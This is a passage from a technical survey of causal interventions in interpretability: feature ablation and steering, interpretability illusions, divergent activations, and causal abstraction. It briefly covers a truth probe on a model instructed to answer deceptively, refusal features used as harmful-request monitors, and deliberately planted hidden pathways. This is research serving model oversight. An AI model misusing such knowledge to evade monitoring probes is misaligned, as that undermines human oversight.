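Another solution is to compare two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without, as Hoang and colleagues do when they ablate single features. In the example above, this gives the correct value, 0.2. But both runs use an altered activation, so later layers may respond to the feature differently than they would in an ordinary run.

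Keeping the error e also has a disadvantage. If the dictionary captures only part of a concept, ablating the feature leaves the rest in e. The model may therefore still use the concept after the feature labeled for it has been ablated.

Researchers also need to report the size of the edit in comparable units. Doubling d_j and halving z_j leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so raising a feature by 1 can change h by different amounts in two dictionaries. It is more informative to report the length of the change to h, or the change in z_j as a multiple of its usual range.

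### Why ablation can understate a role and steering overstate it

Ablating one feature at a time can miss a role that several features share, as it can with redundant attention heads. Suppose four features each add 1 to a model's refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 2. The model then complies only when at least three of the features are ablated. Feature splitting makes such cases more likely because it spreads one concept over several features.

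Hoang and colleagues therefore ablated features in groups. They studied Gemma-2-2B on four tasks that depend on the prompt, such as finding trigger words in a list and giving the label that earlier examples attached to them. For each task, they chose features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, then compared the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating 20 random sets matched for size, frequency and strength of activation. On the trigger-word task, ablating nine features in one autoencoder lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the chosen features lowered accuracy more than ablating the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, though in one case it fell by only 4.3 points. These results support a claim about each group as a whole, but they don't establish that claim for every feature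 in the group.

But a small effect from ablating a single feature doesn't prove that the feature shares its role with others. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) ablated 300 features one at a time, chosen partly because they correlated with whether a model's answers were correct. On average, each ablation changed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Miao, Cho and Ungar conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features. However, steering with the 128 most promising features together didn't help either, and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points.

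Miao and colleagues' method trains a probe to predict correctness from activations, then adjusts the answer probabilities directly, without editing any activations. This improves accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the model uses a distributed signal. The results are compatible both with a role shared by many features and with information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can change a feature by much more than the feature ordinarily varies. Danilov and colleagues labelled features in Gemma-3-4B-IT entirely by their steering effects. They added or subtracted twice the feature's highest activation in their dataset and generated 72 responses for each feature. A language model compared these with 36 ordinary responses and described the most consistent change. The researchers kept a feature only if at least 10 of 12 responses showed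 the change under at least two of six conditions, and then checked it by hand. Filters for activity, wording and other confounds had already reduced about 69,000 features across three layers to 529.

This is a careful way to label a feature's effect under strong steering, such as making the text more formal. But adding twice the highest activation pushes the feature above any value it reaches in the dataset, and subtracting that amount makes it negative, which the encoder can't output. To show that the label also describes the feature's effect in ordinary runs, a researcher would need to repeat the test with values that the feature takes on real inputs.

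Steering experiments also need a control, because disturbing the model in any direction can change its output. Tan and colleagues add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and measure how much of the concept appears. They do the same for the unedited model, and count only the steering effect that exceeds the higher of the two results. They check separately whether the text has become incoherent.

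### What a feature detects and what it changes

A feature can have one accurate label for its inputs and another for its effects. For example, a feature might be active on question marks and raise the probability of "Yes" and "No". According to Hoang and colleagues' summary, Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, whose effect on the model's output makes sense to a person. Choosing features to edit by when they are active can miss the ones that would produce the desired change.

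Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between input-based and output-based descriptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an input-based description predicts which texts activate a feature, while an output-based one predicts what the feature contributes to the text the model generates. The two need different tests, since unseen passages can refute the input-based label "question marks", but refuting the output-based label "raises yes-or-no answers" requires editing the feature.

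Tan and colleagues' benchmark shows that a feature that is selective for a concept is not necessarily good at producing it. Ten AI agents each looked for features matching 20 concepts in dictionaries of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote their own test passages and submitted one feature per concept, which the researchers compared with a feature chosen by experts. Kimi K3, the agent with the best overall score, scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating the concept from controls, close to the experts' 98.9. On steering, it scored 30.3, compared with the experts' 57.8.

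The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because some of their features came from public collections of features already known to steer well. Even so, their average steering score corresponds to a gain of only about 2.3 points on a four-point scale of how strongly the text expresses the concept.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use steering to test whether feature labels are correct. If a feature is labelled "references to Paris", raising its activation should make the model mention Paris more often. They tried such edits on 210 open-ended prompts in four language models. Sparse autoencoders were less successful than the logit lens, which describes an activation by the tokens it favours in the model's vocabulary. They attribute this partly to errors in the autoencoder labels.

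The gap may have other causes. Logit-lens features are tokens the model can output, so their labels already describe effects on the output, whereas autoencoder features are usually labeled from inputs. Bhalla and colleagues also replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, so the autoencoder results include damage from reconstruction error. A failed edit in this test shows that a label is a poor guide to steering, but it may still describe the inputs well.

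Editing every feature in a large dictionary is slow, so researchers often estimate effects by attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the credit for an output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared three attribution methods with the effects of steering 116 features in GPT-2 Small. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects.

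The methods therefore agreed with each other much more than with the interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed used them to explain the output of a separate probe, trained on the features, and then compared the explanations with changes in GPT-2's own output. Some of the disagreement with the interventions could therefore come from differences between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses.

### Taking a truth probe apart

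In a more direct test, Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". A probe's direction separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers wanted to know which of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder were responsible for the direction's effect on the answers.

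They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights w, |w · d_j|, and separately by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed different sets of features with error-preserving ablations and counted how many answers flipped.

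| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing 16 random features did not have the same effect, so the choice of features matters. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. Removing the 16 closest features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, more than twice as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped about half as many answers.

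The alignment ranking is flawed because it ignores activation. Apart from a constant and the reconstruction error, the probe's reading is a sum of terms z_j(w · d_j), so even a well-aligned feature contributes nothing when it is inactive. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's readings, which depends on both activation and alignment. Removing those features flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction, even though the selection didn't use the model's answers. The probe therefore helped to find features that affect the answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which ones.

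The advantage of the shared features may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the same answers that the ablation then measured. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, against 8.5% for 28 features that ranked high only for the probe. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

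In a run with 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times. Removing the shared features flipped 86 of the "True" answers (about 12%) and 4 of the "False" answers (about 4%). Tiwari and colleagues infer that the features supply evidence for "True". The rates do differ, but much less than the raw counts, because there were far more "True" answers to flip.

Removing more features doesn't always have a larger effect. When the researchers removed the shared features cumulatively, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The later features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the earlier effect. The claim that these features affect the answer was true of both groups, but a researcher who tested only the larger group would have thought the effect was modest.

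### Features that match a concept but never respond to it

A feature can point in exactly the right direction and still be inactive whenever its concept appears. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) shows this in a small artificial network that represents 22 concepts in eight dimensions and whose correct directions are known. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on the network and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign. A cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a successful match.

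In a good autoencoder, all 22 concepts had a matching feature. For two of them, the matching feature was never active in 500 samples containing only that concept, although its similarity to the concept was above 0.999. Ablating those features on these samples changed nothing because their values were already zero.

This happened because the network represented some pairs of concepts by nearly opposite directions, v and −v, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each pair. An encoder's coefficients can't be negative, so the feature was active for the concept at v and inactive for the one at −v, even though it seemed to match both when judged by direction alone.

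Such a feature can still steer the model. Bal found that subtracting its direction produces the concept at −v with little effect on other concepts. A steering test alone would therefore have given the wrong answer about when the feature is active, because the feature is effective for producing the concept but useless for detecting it.

These failures were more common in a deliberately poor autoencoder, but the difference is much smaller than the published 77% figure suggests. Bal reports in the abstract that 77% of features that passed the similarity threshold never responded. That figure comes from the first run, where 17 of 22 matches never responded, but only one of those 17 had passed the threshold. In a repeat with stricter control over the computation, 3 of 18 successful matches never responded, compared with 2 of 22 in the good autoencoder.

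Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a successful match, and one of the seven never responded. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models, but the result shows that the problem also occurs outside artificial networks. Researchers can easily check for it by measuring how often a feature is active when its concept is present.

### Effects that change with the context

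A feature with a clear effect may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues ablated single features of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always does the same thing, these changes should point in roughly the same direction, so the researchers measured the average cosine similarity between the changes in different contexts.

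Among features from a task about which country a city is in, about 10,600 had enough data, and only 25 of those had a single consistent direction. Among features from the four prompt-dependent tasks, in which the right answer changes with the prompt, 3 out of 239 did.

Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% of the city features had effects that varied within a few dimensions. For example, a feature for France might favour country names in one sentence and languages in another. Such patterns were rare among the prompt-dependent features. More than half of the features in each group fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues tested for, so these figures don't show what most features do.

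A label can be correct even if the feature's effect on the output varies between prompts. A feature that helps to copy a word should raise the probability of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The label "raises the word to be copied" predicts that variation, while "raises fruit words" doesn't. A good output label has to specify how the effect depends on the context, and the researcher has to test it in contexts where the predicted effects differ.

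The prompt can also change the size of an effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse a study that amplified a set of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the model then classified film reviews. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another, so an average would not describe either result. The model started at 45 with the first template and 86 with the second, which left less room to improve. This may explain the smaller gain, but the study doesn't rule out other explanations.

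### Upgrading a label one test at a time

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each claim separately, so strong support for a feature's description does not count as evidence that the feature has a causal role. The table applies their grades to the label "harmful requests", strengthening the wording only as far as each test allows.

| Wording | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Active on harmful requests" | Read the passages on which the feature is most active | Weak evidence for a description |
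| "Predicts harmful requests on hard cases" | Score the label on unseen text with hard negatives, and compare the feature with its neighbours | Stronger evidence for a description |
| "Changes refusals" | Ablate and steer the feature, and check that refusals change as predicted | Moderate evidence for a mechanistic role |
| "Carries harmfulness in the model's own decision to refuse" | Swap natural values between matched prompts, control for reconstruction error, and test other pathways | Stronger evidence for a mechanistic role |

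For the second wording, if the feature is active on harmless questions about bombings, "violent subject matter" may be a better label. If the feature doesn't activate on dangerous requests in bland language, the researcher should check whether another feature has absorbed them before rejecting the label.

To test the third wording, the researcher predicts before the edit that ablation will lower refusals of harmful requests and that steering will raise refusals of harmless ones. As with heads, the researcher also needs matched random features and unrelated prompts as controls. If ablation has no effect, the researcher changes the label back to "predicts harmful requests" and notes that removing this feature alone didn't change refusals. The next experiment is to ablate it together with similar features.

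A feature may also fail the second test but pass the third. Suppose steering a feature reliably produces refusals, but the feature is active mainly on formal language. The researcher then has good grounds to claim that steering the feature increases refusals, but no grounds for putting "harmful" in its name.

For the fourth wording, the researcher swaps the value of this one coefficient between matched prompts, as in the interchange tests of causal abstraction. Each value then comes from a real input, but its combination with the rest of the activation may still be new to the model. The edit can therefore change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which is one reason to test other pathways too.

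Some uses of a feature can rely on a weaker wording than others. A monitor for harmful requests needs only the second wording, if it does at least as well as a probe trained on the original activations. A steering tool needs the third, plus a comparison with simpler methods and a check for side effects. The fourth matters for explaining why the model refused.

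## Can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

An intervention can produce the output that a hypothesis predicts and still mislead researchers about how the network works. The edit may change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs, in which case the result doesn't show how the network normally produces that output. Lin and Liu call the assumption that no such pathway has opened "pathway exclusivity".

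### How a patch can create a route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason when a researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole component. The direction it describes is the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Activations differ with the concept along the disconnected direction, but the difference doesn't affect anything later in the network. Moving activations along the dormant direction would change the output, but they hardly vary along it on real inputs.

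Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example in which an activation has three coordinates, (h₁, h₂, h₃), and the output is h₂ + h₃. Input A has activation (2, 0, 1) and output 1, and input B has activation (0, 0, 0) and output 0. Coordinate 1 differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. Coordinate 2 could affect the output but is 0 on both inputs. Coordinate 3 causes the difference in output.

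The researcher now patches from A into B along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The value along v is (2 + 0)/√2 = √2 on A and 0 on B.
2. The patch adds the difference times v to B's activation, which is √2 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0).
3. The patched activation is (1, 1, 0), so the output is 1 + 0 = 1.

The output has changed from 0 to 1, the right answer for A, although coordinate 3 is still 0. The difference came from coordinate 1, and the patch moved half of it into coordinate 2.

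To see how a researcher might notice this, suppose coordinates 1 and 2 belong to an MLP and coordinate 3 bypasses it in the residual stream.

| Copied from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole MLP (coordinates 1 and 2) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The value along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

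The patch along v is as good as the patch on the real route if we look only at the output. But neither of the first patch's two parts works alone, and copying the whole MLP doesn't work either.

### The same pattern in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads pass information about which name came first to the name movers, which use it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in this MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names.

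The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later in the model. The researchers therefore split the direction into a disconnected part, which lies within those dimensions, and a connected part, which doesn't. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

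| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results match the worked example. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly favours the right name. The same search in the residual stream found a direction that passes both checks.

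Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so the MLP direction wasn't just fitted to particular examples. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that training stored the order of the names in the MLP.

They expect such directions to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the concept in its input, so its neurons vary with the concept even if the MLP has no role in the task. Its output weights can also write in almost any direction, including the one the later component responds to.

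Their second case was factual recall in GPT2-XL, where patching along one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This helps explain why ROME, which changes a fact by editing one MLP's output weights, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resemble interventions along one direction that rely on a disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route. That is fine if the goal is only to change the answer, but it doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

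### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their own experiments gave results similar to those of Makelov et al., with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but the two groups disagree about what the results mean.

Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, since they have reported about 85% for DAS on another task. They also object to measuring the fall in logit difference, because it can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Here, though, the model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. This is a large effect for one component, even if it rarely switches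 the answer.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that makes the model give one known answer supports only the trivial high-level model "return the source's answer" and would probably not work for other facts.

The deepest disagreement is about the disconnected part. Nothing keeps natural activations from lying partly along directions that later layers ignore, so Wu and colleagues argue that even a correct direction can have a disconnected part. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which has hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Coordinate 3 carries x. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the correct output, 5, but they calculate that patching only its connected part gives 1.8.

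That figure comes from not rescaling the vector. The connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length of about 0.45. A patch uses the direction twice, to measure the difference and to add it back, so the short vector shrinks the effect to 0.45² ≈ 0.2 of its proper size. With the vector scaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 and is no longer a counterexample. But the toy network doesn't support the other side either. Its output is a single number, so the layer has only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1). The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same connected part and also gives 5.

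The worked example gives a better argument for Wu and colleagues' view. We can describe the MLP's two coordinates equally well using v⁺ = (1, 1)/√2 and v⁻ = (1, −1)/√2. On input A, both have the value √2, and they contribute +1 and −1 to the output. In this description, the MLP carries the concept twice, the two copies cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this as a possible reading of their results.

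They call the direction illusory based on two further assumptions: that components such as MLPs are meaningful units, so an explanation shouldn't mix their activations freely, and that strong signals rarely cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their reading because it shows that such directions arise without any learned mechanism in the MLP. Wu and colleagues have to assume that combinations of neurons are as legitimate as whole components as units of explanation, and that a direction's effect under intervention is a fact about the network even if it never appears in ordinary runs.

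Their position supports the claim that patching this direction changes the model's preference, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small normally uses the MLP to track the order of the names. Replacing everything the MLP computed with the values it computes when the names are in the other order didn't move the answer towards the other name.

### Edits outside the natural range

In the worked example, neither input produces the activation (1, 1, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such departures from the natural range are hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids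 this problem.

Grant and colleagues measured the departure in practice using the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the edited activations would have to move to match the natural ones. They also measured how far each edited activation lay from a flat surface fitted to its natural neighbours. In Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three common methods all exceeded the natural baseline on the first measure: adding the average difference between two conditions, inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

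Such a departure is harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore, or if those layers use only the sign of the unusual value and not its size. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. If the edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use, that undermines a claim about the natural mechanism but not a claim that the edit controls the output.

Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful case with a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B activation.

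| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

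Both edits change the class to A. The first works through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs, while the second works through unit 1, which is also active on a natural class-A input. A success rate of 100% can't distinguish the two. In an extended version of this network, the first edit produces class A in some contexts and a third class in others, so a narrow set of test prompts could also miss a side effect.

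Grant and colleagues reduce the departure from natural activations by adding a penalty to DAS. For each swap, the penalty grows with distance from the average of natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce. On synthetic data, training with this penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. In a language model, adding a small penalty to the usual objective also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, and a small departure can still activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

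### Distance is a poor warning sign

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify harmful edits. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, but some interventions activated them. They could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

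On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from natural activations at the edited site had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for identifying wrong-mechanism successes, which is below chance. These successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a hidden pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger edit. On subject–verb agreement, neither distance measure had an AUROC above 0.62.

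Their results also weaken the argument that a high success rate protects against the problem. In GPT-2 small, with three kinds of planted pathway, DAS switched the pronoun in 87% to 91% of tests. In at least 90% of those successes, the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers, because it was easier for DAS to use than the model's own pathway. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal was stronger, the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 small.

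Penalising unusual activations in later layers worked much better than measuring distance at the edited site. In a smaller set of runs on GPT-2 small's pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. In that case, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

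### Checking for a natural pathway

Four checks can expose a created route, but each leaves some possibilities open.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the connected and disconnected parts separately | The connected part does little alone | A route that opens when a connected direction moves too far |
| Use naturally occurring values | The effect appears only at extreme values | An unnatural combination of natural values |
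| Test the downstream steps | The effect disappears when later neurons stay in their normal range | An unusual combination of normal neuron values, or a route through attention |
| Compare with random edits of the same size | Random edits work as well | A created route that only this direction opens |

Separating the parts is simplest in an MLP, where the output weights show which directions have no effect. After layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found no part of the residual stream that leaves all later components unaffected. They instead used the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, which they could do only because earlier work had identified those heads. A weak effect from the connected part is reason for suspicion but not proof, because the rival description in terms of cancelling signals remains possible.

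Copying a value that occurs on natural inputs can still create a combination of values that no natural input produces. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ cancel because they are equal on every natural input. The output is 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying only h₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output becomes 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1. The patch produces the expected answer, the second activation's output, even though h₂ has no net effect on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

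To check the effect downstream, Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. In ordinary runs, this output barely depended on the order of the names. After the patch, the dependence was strong and reversed, as expected if the patch had opened a new route.

Liu and Chen turned the idea into a general test. They rerun the edited model while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. The score is

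(margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

with negative values set to zero. The margin is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer. If clamping lowers it from 4 to 1 and a typical margin is 3, the score is 1, so the decision depended heavily on abnormal activity. When planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, the test identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00.

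It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar natural runs raised the AUROC to 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases, but it was still no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task. Self-repair can also distort the score, because later components may respond to the clamping itself.

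Random edits of the same size are a standard control for steering. Outperforming them is weak evidence that a direction works through the pathway the model normally uses, because a direction that activates a particular dormant pathway will also outperform them easily.

When Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original, unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions scored above 1. The exception came from searches in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded both the direction DAS normally finds and the main directions of variation. On subject–verb agreement, about 30% of the successes from these searches scored above 1 when they excluded one or four main directions. Liu and Chen treat these successes only as candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism. The low rate elsewhere suggests that standard interventions on these tasks rarely succeed by pushing neurons outside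 their normal range. It is almost no evidence against abnormal combinations, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind.

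## Can causal abstraction endorse a false explanation?

A patch can mislead researchers by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Causal abstraction can also mislead them through the alignment map, which pairs activations with the variables of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) restricts this map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions any network that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for that task.

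### A map that does the computing

An invented example shows how this can happen. A network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer has 16 possible states. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) put it in states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other 12 states never occur. The network outputs "true" in states 4 to 7 and "false" in the rest.

Two algorithms could explain this behaviour:

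- Algorithm A stores p, then outputs "true" if p and q are both 1.
- Algorithm B stores whether p and q are equal, then outputs "true" if they are equal and q is 1.

To align either algorithm with the network, a researcher recodes each state as a pair of numbers. States 1 to 4 become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either number alone identifies the input, so the first can serve as the algorithm's stored variable while the second supplies q.

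An interchange intervention replaces the first number with its value on another input. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), the pair (2, 2) becomes (3, 2). No input produces (3, 2), so the researcher can choose which unused state it stands for. Algorithm A predicts "true", so its map sends the pair to state 5, while algorithm B predicts "false", so its map sends it to state 8.

| Base | Source | Pair after the swap | A predicts | State in A's map | B predicts | State in B's map |
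|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | True | 5 | False | 8 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | False | 8 | True | 5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | False | 9 | True | 6 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | True | 7 | True | 7 |

Each algorithm needs three of the 12 new pairs to give "true" and nine to give "false", and the unused states include exactly that many of each. Both maps are invertible and give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, although the algorithms give different results for three of the four swaps in the table. The network only looks up four answers, and the rest of the computation happens in the maps.

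Sutter and colleagues' proof applies the same idea to real-valued activations, one layer at a time. The proof recodes activations from ordinary runs so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. Each variable of the algorithm gets one coordinate, and at least one spare coordinate carries everything else. After a swap, the coordinates still determine all the algorithm's variables, and therefore its output. The map then converts the new combination back into an activation that never occurs naturally and makes the rest of the network give this output.

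The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
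5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. The proof is an idealisation because computers store activations with limited precision. However, the 16-state example shows that a finite network needs only enough unused states. None of the assumptions concerns how the network reaches its answers.

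Keeping edited activations close to natural ones does not avoid the problem, even though Grant and colleagues found, in one regression over 30 trained alignments, that distance from natural activations accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. A very small change to an activation usually leaves the network's answer the same, so a natural activation that leads to "true" has many unused neighbours that also lead to "true". The map can send swapped combinations to those neighbours, however close to natural activations researchers require them to be.

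### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. They compared linear maps with reversible neural networks, which are non-linear and become more flexible with more or wider layers. They measured IIA on held-out inputs.

The first task was the equality task from the original DAS experiments, in which a network decides whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. In trained networks, linear maps found the two equalities accurately in the first layer but much less accurately in the third. Non-linear maps scored close to 100% in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. Non-linear maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%. The theorem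 assumes the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the random network.

The second task was indirect-object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the first or second person named was the giver, and the algorithm answered with the other person's name. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them after full training, though less accurately.

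In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two inputs are equal. A network could compute "a and b" and "b and c" separately, then join them with "or". It could also compute b and "a or c", then join them with "and". The researchers intervened during training to make each network store one algorithm's variables in its second layer.

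| Network trained to store | Algorithm tested | IIA with linear maps | IIA with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| "a and b", "b and c" | b, "a or c" | About 75% | Close to 100% |
| b, "a or c" | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| b, "a or c" | "a and b", "b and c" | About 65% | About 100% |

With non-linear maps, an algorithm that the researchers hadn't trained the network to use therefore scored about as high as the right one. This is a more serious failure than a high score on a random network, because a researcher studying a trained model would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

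### Simpler maps work as training proceeds

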